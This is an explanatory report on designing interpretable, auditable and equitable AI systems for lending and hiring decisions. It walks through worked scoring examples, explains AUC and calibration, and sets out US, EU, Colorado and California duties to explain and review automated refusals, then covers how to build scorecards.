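# Interpretability, auditability and equity as design requirements for AI systems used in corporate decisions

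## What the three requirements mean, and an example to follow

Banks, insurers and employers increasingly use AI systems to decide, or help decide, who gets a loan, a policy or a job interview. Such a system estimates how likely an outcome is, such as a borrower defaulting, and the company uses the estimate to decide whether to make an offer. Three requirements for these systems recur in laws, regulators' guidance and research. Interpretability means that someone can explain why the system reached a particular decision. Auditability means that people who did not build the system can reconstruct the decision and check it. Equity means that the company knows how its decisions affect different groups of people and can defend the differences.

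All three requirements are much easier to build in than to add later. If nobody stores an input in March, it won't be available when a customer complains in June, and a court's request for an explanation won't make an unreadable model readable. *Auditable Agents* (2026), a paper on AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, argues for treating auditability as "a first-class design requirement, not an afterthought", and the same applies to interpretability and equity.

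### From data to a decision

*De-Risking Automated Decisions* (Caetano, Davis and colleagues, 2022) describes how a bank might build a loan system. Developers collect training data, which are records of past customers who repaid their loans or defaulted. A learning algorithm finds patterns in these records that go with repayment or default. It produces a second algorithm, the model, which takes a new applicant's data and returns a probability.

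That probability is a score, and the bank must choose a cut-off to turn it into a decision. According to FinRegLab's *AI FAQS*, a guide to lending models for non-technical readers, lenders sort applicants into tiers by their probability of default, then choose which tiers to accept based on market conditions and how much risk they are willing to take.

The example is a fictional lender that receives 10,000 applications a year. Its model uses inputs such as the debt-to-income ratio (monthly debt payments as a share of monthly income) and card utilisation (the share of their credit card limits that applicants have already used) to predict each applicant's probability of default. The lender refuses everyone above 10%.

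A 10% cut-off suits a lender that loses nine times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan. If the lender earns G on a repaid loan and loses L on a default, lending to someone with default probability p earns (1 − p)G − pL on average. This falls to zero at p = G/(G + L), which is 10% when L is nine times G. If the ratio of L to G changes, the right cut-off changes too, even if the model stays the same.

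One applicant has a predicted default risk of 16%, so the lender refuses the loan. If the score is accurate, 84 out of 100 people like this applicant would have repaid, so it doesn't show that this applicant would have defaulted.

Real systems usually have more parts. In July 2025 the student lender Earnest paid $2.5 million to settle allegations that no court had tested. According to the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025), the allegations were that Earnest used a model alongside a "Knockout Rule" that automatically turned people down for their immigration status, and that its staff also made arbitrary assessments. Earnest had allegedly trained its models on discretionary human decisions too. Business rules and people can therefore affect decisions both before the model is trained and after it produces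 a score. If the knockout rule turned an applicant away, even a perfect explanation of the model would give the wrong reason for the rejection.

The three requirements therefore apply to the whole decision system, meaning the model together with its data, cut-off, business rules and human steps.

### Is the score any good?

The lender can't find out from its training data, because a flexible model can more or less memorise the cases it learned from. It has to set aside some past loans before training, known as held-out test data, and score them afterwards. The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, expects companies to make clear which data they used for training, for testing and as a final holdout. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), guidance from the US standards institute, adds that test data should represent the conditions in which the company expects to use the system. This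 is difficult for lenders because they only observe repayment on loans they made. Once the 10% cut-off is in force, the lender stops learning how people above it would have behaved.

The usual measure of performance on test data is AUC (short for "area under the curve"), the chance that the model ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random repayer. *A Functional Representation of Credit Behavior for Probability of Default Modeling* (2026) gives it as a count of pairs. Match every defaulter with every repayer. Let C be the number of pairs in which the defaulter has the higher score, D the number in which the repayer does, and T the number of ties. Then

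AUC = (C + ½T) / (C + D + T)

A value of 0.5 means no ranking power and 1 means a perfect ranking.

Of five borrowers who took loans before the lender adopted its cut-off, two defaulted, with scores of 16% and 8%, and three repaid, with scores of 12%, 9% and 4%. Pairing each defaulter with each repayer gives six pairs. The defaulter at 16% scored higher than all three repayers, and the defaulter at 8% scored higher than only one, so four pairs are in the right order and the AUC is 4/6, or about 0.67.

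If every score is halved, the order stays the same, so the AUC is still 0.67. But with a 10% cut-off, the lender refuses two applicants using the original scores and none using the halved ones. The applicant whose score fell from 16% to 8% now gets a loan. AUC doesn't measure calibration, which is how closely predicted frequencies match observed ones. If the scores are calibrated, about 16 in 100 people with a score near 16% should default.

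AUC can miss very large changes in calibration. In a 200,000-loan calculation in *Which Loans, Not How Many* (2026), a shift in the calibration level changed the attainable AUC by only 0.0034. At the zero point of the score scale, the same shift raises the chance of default from about 23% to about 62%. Critics have complained about this gap for years, as *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation Practices* (2025) notes, yet *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026) still lists AUC among the quantities "of primary interest in credit scoring". That focus seems too narrow for a lender with a fixed cut-off. *CredWise* (2026), a design for a credit-risk system, shows one way to separate calibration from ranking. It passes the model's raw probability through a separately fitted correction curve and compares only the corrected number with the cut-off (0.23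 in that system). The developers can then measure the quality of the probabilities without affecting the ranking.

Calibration also matters within groups. Lecture notes from the University of Toronto give the example of COMPAS, a score that US courts have used to predict reoffending. Women reoffended less often than men with the same score, so a score that ignored sex overstated women's risk. A lender's scores could likewise be right on average but too high for one group.

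### A question for each requirement

People use "interpretability" and "explainability" inconsistently. In the interviews behind *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025), 10 of 15 participants tied "interpretability" to a model's inner workings, and 10 of 15 tied "explainability" to its outputs, regardless of how the model works inside. NIST uses "explainability" for how a system made a decision and "interpretability" for why. Questions that a company can pass or fail are more useful to it than these terms.

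Interpretability means that the company can explain why the system refused a particular person. The explanation is easiest to check with an interpretable model, one whose full calculation a trained person can follow without a second tool. An analyst can start from the applicant's debts, income and card balances and work out the 16% on paper. An opaque model, such as a neural network or a large set of decision trees, is too big or complicated for that, so the company has to estimate the reasons by another method and then show that the estimate matches what the model computes. NIST (2021), in its principles for explainable AI, asks that an explanation be understandable to its user and correctly reflect how the system produced the output. It asks for both because an explanation can be easy to understand and still misstate how the system produced the output.

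The refusal is auditable if an outsider can reconstruct it. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) defines auditability as the capacity for systematic, independent evaluation against standards fixed in advance, "regardless of whether the system is inherently transparent or explainable". A practical test is to have an outsider rerun the decision from its stored record. They should get both the 16% and the refusal, which are separate results because the same 16% would mean approval under a 20% cut-off. *Auditable Decision Models with Learned Abstention and Real-Time Steering* (Chandrasekaran, 2026) accordingly separates the model's output from the policy that acts on it, and records both with their versions. The outsider must also be able to trust the record, which is why *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), in its discussion of AI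 agents, includes evidence of tampering under auditability.

Equity concerns whom the system refuses more often and whether the company can justify the difference. Suppose the lender's applicants belong to two protected groups, which are groups that share a characteristic covered by discrimination law, such as race or sex.

| | Applicants | Approved | Refused | Selection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
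| Group A | 6,000 | 3,600 | 2,400 | 60% |
| Group B | 4,000 | 1,800 | 2,200 | 45% |
| Total | 10,000 | 5,400 | 4,600 | 54% |

The selection rate is the share of a group's applicants who get the loan, and group B's is three quarters of group A's. It is harder to tell whether the lender can justify the gap, because the table is consistent with several possibilities. Perhaps people in group B carry more debt relative to their income, and that predicts default. Perhaps the scores overstate group B's risk. Or perhaps another model would predict just as well with a smaller gap, and nobody looked for it.

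Withholding an applicant's group from a model does little to make its decisions equitable. *Classification*, a chapter of an online textbook on fairness in machine learning, explains that many other inputs correlate slightly with group membership, and enough of them together can reveal it. NIST points out that even a system with balanced predictions across demographic groups may shut out people with disabilities or poor internet access.

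### Each can hold without the others

The US government sued iTutorGroup, an online tutoring company, over how it screened job applicants. The law firm Seyfarth stresses that the complaint described nothing resembling sophisticated AI, only application software that asked for a date of birth and rejected women of 55 or older and men of 60 or older. Anyone could understand that rule, but if the allegations are right, it was plain age discrimination. HR Dive reports that it came to light because a rejected applicant applied again with a later birth date and got an interview. The company denied the allegations and paid $365,000 to settle.

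A readable model can also leave no record to audit. Suppose the lender uses a scorecard of a dozen weights on a single page, revises it every quarter and overwrites the old file. Any analyst could have explained the 16% in February, but by May nobody can show which weights produced it. This scenario is plausible, since Verma and colleagues report that developers often regard documentation as time-consuming and optional.

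The lender might instead keep complete logs of an opaque model. Every replay returns 16%, but it would do so just as reliably if the model had learned an accidental pattern in the training data. According to a white paper from SAFE, a financial research institute in Frankfurt, the applicant cannot contest the score of such an opaque model, and the lender struggles to tell whether it is wrong.

Equity can also exist without the other two properties, at least in principle. An opaque model with no logs might happen to treat both groups defensibly, but the company would have little beyond approval counts to show anyone who asked for a justification. The evidence for equity therefore depends heavily on interpretability and auditability.

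### Who is asking

The same refusal also needs to be explained differently to different people, as the Apple Card affair showed. In 2019 customers complained on Twitter that the card's bank, Goldman Sachs, gave women lower credit limits than their husbands. The New York State Department of Financial Services' *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021) analysed data on nearly 400,000 applicants and found no unlawful discrimination. For every person who had complained to the department, the bank could tell the regulator which factors were behind its decision, such as income, debts and missed payments. But it had left the customers themselves unsure of the reasons, and the department faulted it for this.

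Applicants need the main reasons in plain words, soon enough to correct a mistake or address the cause. The person at 16% can use "Your card balances are close to their limits" but not a list of 400 model inputs.

The employee who reviews the refusal and can overturn it needs those reasons too, along with the application, how far the score was from the cut-off, and some idea of where the model tends to go wrong. Without this information, the reviewer can do little except agree with the score.

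Internal validators check the model for the company but did not build it, so they have limited interest in a single refusal. They need the training and test data, the AUC and calibration results, and an account of how the model behaves across all applicants. The ICO calls such an account a global explanation, as opposed to a local explanation of one result. Caetano and colleagues describe a scheme in which the business itself is the first line of defence, a separate risk and compliance function is the second, and internal audit, which reports directly to the board, is the third.

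Outside auditors want much of the same material, but they also want to verify it themselves, which requires access to logs, data and documentation, and the ability to replay decisions. Verma and colleagues note that companies rarely publish their internal audits and that outsiders don't regard these audits as independent.

Regulators look for patterns across thousands of decisions, preferably in a form that lets them compare lenders. Bauer, Franke and colleagues (2026) argue in *Institutionalizing Explainability in Credit Scoring* that no single format can serve everybody, and that a compromise document would overwhelm consumers and still give supervisors little information about how the model behaves. They propose two standard reports, one for the person who wants to contest a decision and one for the supervisor.

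## What the law requires a company to explain, record and review

Bauer and colleagues' two standard reports are only a proposal, but the law already requires lenders to explain refusals to applicants. From 2027, new laws in the US and the EU will also require notices, logs and human review, and will extend some of these duties to employers and insurers. It is hard to design a system around legal phrases such as "specific reasons" or "meaningful information", but engineers can turn most of the duties behind them into checks to run on a past decision.

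### Refusing credit in the United States

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires US lenders to give specific reasons for an adverse decision, which means a refusal, a termination or a materially worse offer. Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires lenders to state the principal reasons for the decision. Telling applicants that they fell short of internal standards or failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough. The fictional lender must therefore tell its applicant which factors raised the estimated default risk to 16%, not just that 16% was above the cut-off.

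A lender has 30 days from receiving a complete application to notify the applicant. According to America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?*, the lender can either state its reasons in the notice or tell applicants that they have 60 days to ask for them. If an applicant asks, the lender has 30 days to answer. A lender that waits to be asked may therefore have to give its reasons up to 90 days after the refusal, so it needs to store whatever it would use to work them out.

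The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which is responsible for Regulation B, also publishes an official interpretation of it. Its *Comment for 1002.9* requires that the reasons "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The notice has to list a principal reason, such as the age of the applicant's car, even if the applicant can't see what it has to do with repaying a loan. But the lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against someone, so "length of residence" is enough. Regulation B doesn't set a number of reasons, though the CFPB thinks listing more than four is unlikely to help.

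The interpretation also describes two ways to pick the reasons. The lender can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who only just passed, or with the average for all applicants. The largest shortfalls become the principal reasons. Suppose another lender uses a scorecard on which more points mean less risk:

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
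|---|---|---|---|
| Card utilisation | 20 | 35 | 32 |
| Debt-to-income ratio | 30 | 40 | 48 |
| Length of credit history | 15 | 18 | 30 |

Compared with people who narrowly passed, the applicant falls short by 15 points on card utilisation, 10 on debt-to-income ratio and 3 on length of credit history, so the top two reasons are card utilisation and debt-to-income ratio. Compared with all applicants, the shortfalls are 12, 18 and 15, so the top two are debt-to-income ratio and length of credit history. Both lists would be acceptable, even though they give the same applicant different reasons for the same score. The comparison with people who narrowly passed is probably more useful to someone who wants to reapply. The lender should choose the comparison group in advance and record it, or nobody will be able to check the reasons later.

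Both methods work only if each factor has its own points, which an opaque model doesn't provide. The CFPB accepts other methods if their results are substantially similar to either method's, and the accuracy requirement applies to them too.

The reasons a lender must give also depend on the stage at which the application was refused. If the model refused it, the reasons must come from the factors the model scored. If the application passed the model but an employee then refused it, they must come from what the employee reviewed, even if the model had used the same information. If the score was borderline and an employee refused the application after further review, the reasons must come from both. If an automatic rule ended the application, the lender must disclose the specific factor that triggered the rule. A lender with a knockout rule like the one alleged at Earnest would have to state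 that factor on the notice. The software therefore needs to record both the score and the stage that led to the refusal.

The Fair Credit Reporting Act separately requires lenders that buy credit scores to disclose the key factors that lowered a score they used. The CFPB says this list doesn't satisfy the duty to give reasons for refusing credit, because the factors behind a purchased score may differ from the factors behind the lender's own decision.

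The CFPB applied these rules to AI in two circulars. In 2022 it took the position that a lender can't use a complex algorithm if this leaves it unable to give specific and accurate reasons. In 2023 it warned lenders against picking the nearest reason from a sample form when it didn't reflect the real one. The bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents in May 2025, but withdrawing a circular doesn't remove the duty it interprets. The Act itself requires specific reasons, and Regulation B repeats the requirement without any exception for complex models.

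### What US bank supervisors look for

Regulation B covers what lenders must tell applicants, while bank supervisors are more concerned with whether a bank understands its own models. Their main text is *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2), which the Federal Reserve issued in April 2026 with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. It replaced SR 11-7, the standard since 2011.

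SR 26-2 describes sound practice over a model's life. A bank generally validates a model before first using it, then compares its predictions with actual outcomes and monitors it as customers and markets change. The bank keeps an inventory of its models, documents them, and subjects them to "effective challenge", a critical review by experts who are independent of the developers and have enough standing in the bank to get changes made. For models whose theory is hard to evaluate, the agencies suggest measures of interpretability or comparisons with other models. The same practices apply to models bought from vendors, even when the vendor won't share its code or data.

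The guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and the agencies promise not to criticise a bank for ignoring it, although they can still act against unsafe practices or violations of law. Its definition of a model leaves out fixed rules with no statistical theory behind them, so it doesn't cover a knockout rule. The guidance also excludes generative AI, such as language models, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks on its own, because both are "novel and rapidly evolving". A bank can therefore follow SR 26-2 when it scores applicants with decision trees, but has to work out its own controls if it uses a language model to read their bank statements. *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion article in American Banker, criticises this gap.

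The OCC, which supervises national banks, partly filled the gap on 4 November 2026 with *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its examiners. The OCC uses "super intelligence" to mean AI, following a recent executive order. According to a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), the framework covers credit decisions and has six parts: purpose, risk, control, oversight, resilience and assurance. Examiners may consider whether a bank has documented what a system is for, what data it can use and when a person must step in. A bank can classify a system's risk by the consequences of failure and by how much the system decides on its own, regardless of how advanced the technology is.

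The OCC's framework creates no new duties. Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that the OCC doesn't expect banks to assess themselves against it. A bank can still use it to predict an examiner's questions.

Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, thinks the OCC's framework fails borrowers. Its main complaint, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026), is that the framework doesn't address the risk of AI models rejecting creditworthy people without a clear reason. The group also objects that the OCC left out the principle that boards and senior managers are ultimately responsible for a bank's risks, and that the framework is inconsistent about whether AI is a separate risk category.

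The main complaint is stronger as a criticism of supervision than of the law. Regulation B already requires the explanation that Better Markets wants for every AI refusal, but the requirement is less effective if examiners don't check whether the reasons are accurate. Morrison Foerster's summary partly supports the point about boards. The framework mentions them, but only to list things they "may" do, such as naming accountable executives. The alleged inconsistency seems less serious. The OCC allows but doesn't require a bank to set a separate risk appetite for AI, which is consistent, though not very helpful.

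### Explanations under EU data protection law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018 and covers automated decisions in any industry. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's examples include the automatic refusal of an online loan application. A company can make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, a law authorises them, or the person has explicitly consented. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, put their case and contest the decision. Article 15 adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

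The EU's Court of Justice has narrowed two ways companies used to get around these articles. One was for one company to calculate a score and another to act on it, which the Court addressed in its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023 (case C-634/21). A bank had refused someone a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave them a low score. When the applicant asked how the score worked, SCHUFA outlined its method but withheld the weights as a trade secret, and it argued that the bank had made the decision. The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant could have been left without an explanation, since the bank didn't know how the score worked and SCHUFA would have had no duty to explain it.

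A credit agency therefore can't assume that its customers will do the explaining. A lender also can't assume that an employee's signature counts as genuine human involvement and takes a decision outside Article 22. The Court set no numerical threshold for how "strongly" a decision must draw on a score, but in the SCHUFA case a poor score led to refusal almost every time. A company can at least measure how often its final decisions depart from the score.

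Companies could also try to avoid the duty to explain by withholding the explanation as a trade secret, or by giving one that nobody could use. In the Dun & Bradstreet Austria case (C-203/22), a mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. On 27 February 2025, the Court held that she was entitled to know the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step wouldn't be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The Court suggested that the company could tell her how far a change in her data would have led to a different result.

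Suppose a lender tells an applicant who scored 16% that lower card balances would have brought the score under 10%. Researchers call this a counterfactual explanation, and an engineer can test it by entering those balances into the model and checking the new score.

The Court also held that a company can't use trade secrecy as a blanket reason to refuse an explanation. If it believes explaining a decision would reveal protected information, it must give that information to the regulator or court, which weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the applicant's right to an explanation. So the company needs full documentation of its model ready to hand over in confidence, even if the applicant never sees it.

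A notice that satisfies US law could easily fall short of the European standard. "Length of residence" names a factor without describing how the company used it, and the Court's judgment requires more than that. A lender that operates in both the US and Europe would do better to design for the European standard and derive the US notice from it.

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act regulates the system as well as the decision. It classes certain uses as high-risk, including assessing people's creditworthiness, screening job applicants, and pricing life and health insurance. It divides the duties between the provider, which supplies an AI system, and the deployer, which uses it, though a company can be both, such as a bank that builds its own credit model.

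Three articles concern how the provider designs the system. Article 12 requires the system to record events automatically throughout its life, so that people can trace problems and monitor how it runs. Article 13 requires that deployers be able to interpret the output, and that the provider give them instructions covering the system's accuracy, its known limits and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups. Article 14 requires the system to be designed so that people can oversee it effectively. They must be able to understand what it can and can't do, notice when they are relying on it too much, override its output and stop it.

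Article 26 requires the deployer to follow the system's instructions, assign oversight to people with the right training and authority, monitor the system, and keep the logs under its control. The deployer must also make sure the input data it controls are relevant and representative, and tell people when it uses a high-risk system to make or help make decisions about them.

Article 86 then gives a person the right to get from the deployer "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. The right applies when a decision is based on a high-risk system's output and significantly affects the person in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, it doesn't require the decision to be solely automated. If a loan officer really thinks about the 16% before refusing, the applicant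 might have no claim under Article 22 but still have one under Article 86.

These duties were to apply from August 2026. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 moved them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, which include those used for credit scoring and hiring. The GDPR already requires much of the explanation, so the delay gives companies only limited relief.

### Colorado and California

Colorado and California will start regulating automated decisions on 1 January 2027. Colorado's law, SB 26-189, replaces a 2024 AI law that never took effect, while California is adding rules to its privacy act. Both states' rules cover lending, housing, education, employment and healthcare, and Colorado's also cover insurance and essential government services.

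California's and Colorado's rules differ most in which systems they cover. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) explains in *A view from DC* that California's rules apply only when a system substantially replaces human decision-making, so a company can avoid them if a qualified person analyses each output and can change the decision. Colorado's law also applies to a system that guides or assists a decision, as long as the output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome. Colorado sets no minimum company size, while California exempts smaller businesses, broadly those with less than about $28 million in annual revenue, unless they handle or sell a lot of personal data. California's privacy act also exempts personal information covered by the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, the federal financial privacy law. This excludes much of a lender's application data, so California's rules will probably affect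 employers more than banks.

California requires more of the disclosure before the decision. The company must tell people which categories of data affect the output, how it uses the output and what humans do in the process. It must also offer them either a way to opt out of the automated decision or an appeal to a person who can overturn it. There are exceptions, including some systems that only assess a job applicant's ability to do the work and don't discriminate unlawfully. After the decision, people can ask how the system used their information and what it produced.

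In Colorado, a company only has to post a prominent public notice before a decision, and it provides most of the detail after an adverse outcome. It then has 30 days to explain the decision and the system's role in it in plain language, according to *科羅拉多州新AI監管法徵意見 聚焦自動化決策技術責任* (葉, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the law. The person can correct wrong data and ask for human review. Developers must tell deployers about a system's intended uses, limitations and categories of training data, and deployers must keep records.

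The right to correct data doesn't extend to scores or predictions. The applicant at 16% could correct a record of a debt they had already paid off, but they couldn't demand that the lender change the 16% itself. The lender should still be able to rerun the decision with the right figure, so that the correction can affect the outcome.

Colorado left many details to its attorney general. The Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* sets out the timetable, with a first draft in August, a hearing on 26 October and final rules due before the law takes effect. Business groups criticized the interim draft of 6 October, which presumed that a system's output had influenced a decision whenever the decision-maker had reviewed the output and reached a consistent result. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making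 Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objected on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that this presumption would apply even when a trained reviewer agreed with the system for independent reasons, and so would penalize accurate systems.

This objection has some merit, but the presumption only makes the law's duties apply and doesn't forbid the decision. The company can also rebut it with evidence from the time of the decision, such as a record that the reviewer had independently examined substantial information. It would need such a record anyway to show that its human review was genuine.

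Crenshaw's practical complaints are harder to dismiss. The draft required companies to name every source of personal data, including sources further up a vendor's supply chain. If third parties held relevant data, companies had 15 days to list them all. Companies also had to disclose a person's final score on request, which Crenshaw fears would help people reverse-engineer the model. One score reveals very little, but an organised group could learn more by collecting thousands.

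The Chamber also wanted at least 12 months to comply after publication of the final rules. The attorney general's office had offered only to focus on "egregious and intentional violations", which Crenshaw points out isn't binding. Technology and banking groups made similar complaints about timing and conflicts with existing laws, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*. However, 葉 reports that individuals can't sue under the law, and that until 2030 companies get 60 days to fix a violation unless it was deliberate or repeated.

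By contrast, the privacy organisation EPIC joined the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay in asking Colorado for stronger rules. At the federal level, the National Consumer Law Center (2026) told Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee that AI does not change the need for strong consumer protection, and urged them to preserve existing protections.

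The outcome of the litigation is less clear. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reports that Elon Musk's company xAI sued over the earlier Colorado law in April 2026 and that enforcement is suspended. But Colorado has since replaced that law, and Zweifel-Keegan, writing six weeks after Mills, still gives 1 January as the deadline. A company would be unwise to count on a suspension. It should also check the final rules, especially on data sources and the disclosure of scores, before building anything that depends on the October draft.

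### The duties as a checklist

| Duty | Who holds it | Evidence that would show compliance | Date it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give specific principal reasons for an adverse credit decision (Regulation B) | US lenders | In a sample of refusals, every stated reason matches a factor the model scored, a rule that fired or something an employee reviewed; no principal reason is missing; notices went out within 30 days | Already in force |
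| Validate, monitor and document models (SR 26-2; guidance only) | Mainly US banks with over $30 billion in assets | A validation report from before first use; regular comparisons of predicted and actual defaults; an up-to-date model inventory | 17 April 2026 |
| Explain the logic of an automated decision (GDPR Article 15) | The company that decides, or whose score strongly determines the decision | A plain account of how the company used the person's data; a rerun that confirms any claim about what would have changed the result | Since 25 May 2018 |
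| Allow human intervention and challenge (GDPR Article 22) | The same companies | Records of challenges, reviewers and outcomes, including reversals that took effect | Since 25 May 2018 |
| Log events automatically (AI Act Article 12) | Provider | A tester can pick a past decision and find its events in the log | 2 December 2027 |
| Make outputs interpretable and oversight possible (AI Act Articles 13 and 14) | Provider | Instructions with accuracy figures and known limits; a test in which a reviewer overrides an output and stops the system | 2 December 2027 |
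| Oversee the system, keep its logs and inform people (AI Act Article 26) | Deployer | Named and trained reviewers; stored logs; checks on input data; copies of notices | 2 December 2027 |
| Explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision (AI Act Article 86) | Deployer | An explanation that matches the record of what the model, rules and staff each did | 2 December 2027 |
| Give notice, describe adverse outcomes, correct data and offer human review (Colorado SB 26-189) | Deployer, with documentation from the developer | A public notice; descriptions sent within 30 days; reruns with corrected data; records of reviews | 1 January 2027 |
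| Give notice before use, provide access, and offer an opt-out or a human appeal (California) | Businesses covered by the state's privacy act | Notices dated no later than data collection; a working alternative process, or appeals that can reverse a decision | 1 January 2027 |

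## Building a model whose reasoning can be read directly

A lender that has to name the factors behind a refusal can read them directly from an interpretable model, because they are part of the calculation. The main types of interpretable model are scorecards, small decision trees or rule lists, and generalized additive models. Scorecards still dominate much of regulated lending, according to *Measuring Learned Monotone Temporal Aggregation at Matched Admissibility* (Tan, 2026).

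### A scorecard for the lender

The fictional lender builds its scorecard from 20,000 past loans, of which 17,600 ended in repayment and 2,400 in default. It divides each input into ranges, called bins, and calculates a weight of evidence (WoE) for each bin:

WoE = ln(bin's share of all repaid loans / bin's share of all defaults)

Borrowers who used more than 80% of their card limits account for 15% of the repaid loans and 40% of the defaults, so the WoE of that bin is ln(0.15 / 0.40), or −0.98. A bin with a WoE of zero has the same default rate as the loans overall.

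A logistic regression then fits an intercept a and one coefficient b for each input:

ln(odds) = a + b₁WoE₁ + b₂WoE₂ + …

The odds are the chance of repayment divided by the chance of default. The coefficients correct for overlap between inputs. For example, people whose credit cards are at their limit often have other debts too, so adding up the weights of evidence (WoEs) without coefficients would count some of the same evidence twice.

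Lenders usually rescale the result into points, which are easier to add up by hand. The documentation for toad, a software package for building scorecards, gives an example in which 600 points mean odds of 50 to 1 and every 20 extra points double the odds:

Score = 487.12 + 28.854 × ln(odds)

Here 28.854 is 20 / ln 2, and 487.12 is chosen so that odds of 50 to 1 give a score of 600. The lender's 10% limit is equivalent to odds of 9 to 1, which give a score of 550.5, so an applicant needs at least 551.

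Everyone starts with 545 points, which come from the regression's intercept of 1.99. Each bin then contributes 28.854 × b × WoE points, where b is the variable's coefficient and WoE is the bin's weight of evidence. Card utilisation has a coefficient of 0.7, and the bin for using more than 80% of the limits has a WoE of −0.98, so falling in that bin changes the score by 28.854 × 0.7 × (−0.98), or about −20 points.

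| Input (coefficient) | Points for each bin | Applicant | Applicant's points | Average points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card utilisation (0.7) | Under 30%: +14; 30–80%: 0; over 80%: −20 | 92% | −20 | +3 |
| Debt-to-income ratio (0.5) | Under 20%: +7; 20–40%: 0; over 40%: −8 | 45% | −8 | +1 |
| Missed payments in two years (1.0) | None: +13; one: −20; two or more: −46 | None | +13 | +5 |
| Monthly income (0.5) | Under $3,000: −6; $3,000–6,000: 0; over $6,000: +5 | $6,500 | +5 | 0 |

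The refused applicant scores 545 − 20 − 8 + 13 + 5 = 535. Converting the score back gives ln(odds) = (535 − 487.12) / 28.854 = 1.66, or odds of about 5.25 to 1, which matches the 16% default risk.

To find the reasons, the lender compares the applicant's points on each input with the average, which in this example covers all past borrowers. The applicant is 23 points below average on card utilisation, 9 below on debt-to-income ratio, and above average on the rest, so those two inputs are the principal reasons. The CFPB lets lenders calculate these averages while developing the scorecard, so the lender can set them before making any decisions.

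The table also shows what would have changed the decision. Bringing utilisation down to 80% would add 20 points, giving the applicant a passing score of 555. Paying off other debts without touching the cards would add at most 15 points and leave them at 550, one point short. Nobody who uses more than 80% of their limits can pass, because even the best possible values on the other three inputs would give a score of only 550. The scorecard therefore contains an implicit knockout rule, which the lender can see before launch and decide whether to keep.

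### Where scorecards become hard to read

In *When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?*, Poretschkin (2026) built two scorecards from data on 150,000 borrowers. An algorithm chose the bins for one, and people chose them by hand for the other. The scorecards' AUCs were almost the same, at 0.852 and 0.850. The algorithm made more income bins, including two neighbouring ones each worth −3 points, which a person would probably have merged.

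The published tables also contain what looks like a misprint. On the hand-drawn card, the bin for people who have been at least 90 days late has a WoE of 0.396 but gets −35 points. In all the card's other bins, the points and the WoE have the same sign, so a careful reader can spot the problem without seeing any code.

How a lender draws its bins could affect whether the EU AI Act applies. The European Commission's non-binding guidelines might exclude a logistic regression with hand-drawn bins from the Act's definition of AI, but probably not one whose bins an algorithm constructed. Poretschkin finds the guidelines confusing on this point, so choosing a binning method to avoid the Act would be risky for a lender.

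A very simple scorecard can be easy to read but too coarse. *Learning an Interpretable Risk Scoring System for Maximizing Decision Net Benefit* (Chi and Birbil, 2026) gives an example with five inputs and whole-number points, where more points mean more risk. Credit utilisation is rounded to the nearest 10% and earns one point per 10%. A total of 9 points or less means a 2.8% risk of serious delinquency, and 10 to 14 points means 14.0%. Someone under 52 with no late payments, no property loans and fewer than eight credit lines has 9 points at 94% utilisation and 10 at 96%, so a lender with a 10% risk cut-off would accept them in the first case and flag them in the second. The example only illustrates the method, but a lender should look for jumps like this near its own cut-off.

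Correlated inputs cause a less visible problem. Suppose the lender replaces card utilisation with three versions of it: utilisation on all cards, utilisation on the largest card, and total card balance. The regression might split the applicant's 23-point shortfall roughly evenly among them, just under 8 points each. Debt-to-income ratio, with a shortfall of 9, would then become the first reason on the notice, although nothing about the applicant has changed. Poretschkin removes any input with a variance inflation factor above 10, which means the other inputs together explain more than 90% of its variation. A builder could also group related inputs and report them as one reason.

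Some inputs are hard to understand. A scorecard in *Transparency, Auditability and eXplainability of Machine Learning Models in Credit Scoring* (2020) gives 30 points for an input called "NoValidMSinceMostRecentInqexcl7days", which seems to mark people with no valid record of a recent credit inquiry. Another input, "ExternalRiskEstimate", adds at most 14 points. Its name is clearer, but it seems to be a score from another model, so readers have to know how that model works to understand what the input measures.

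### Small trees and rule lists

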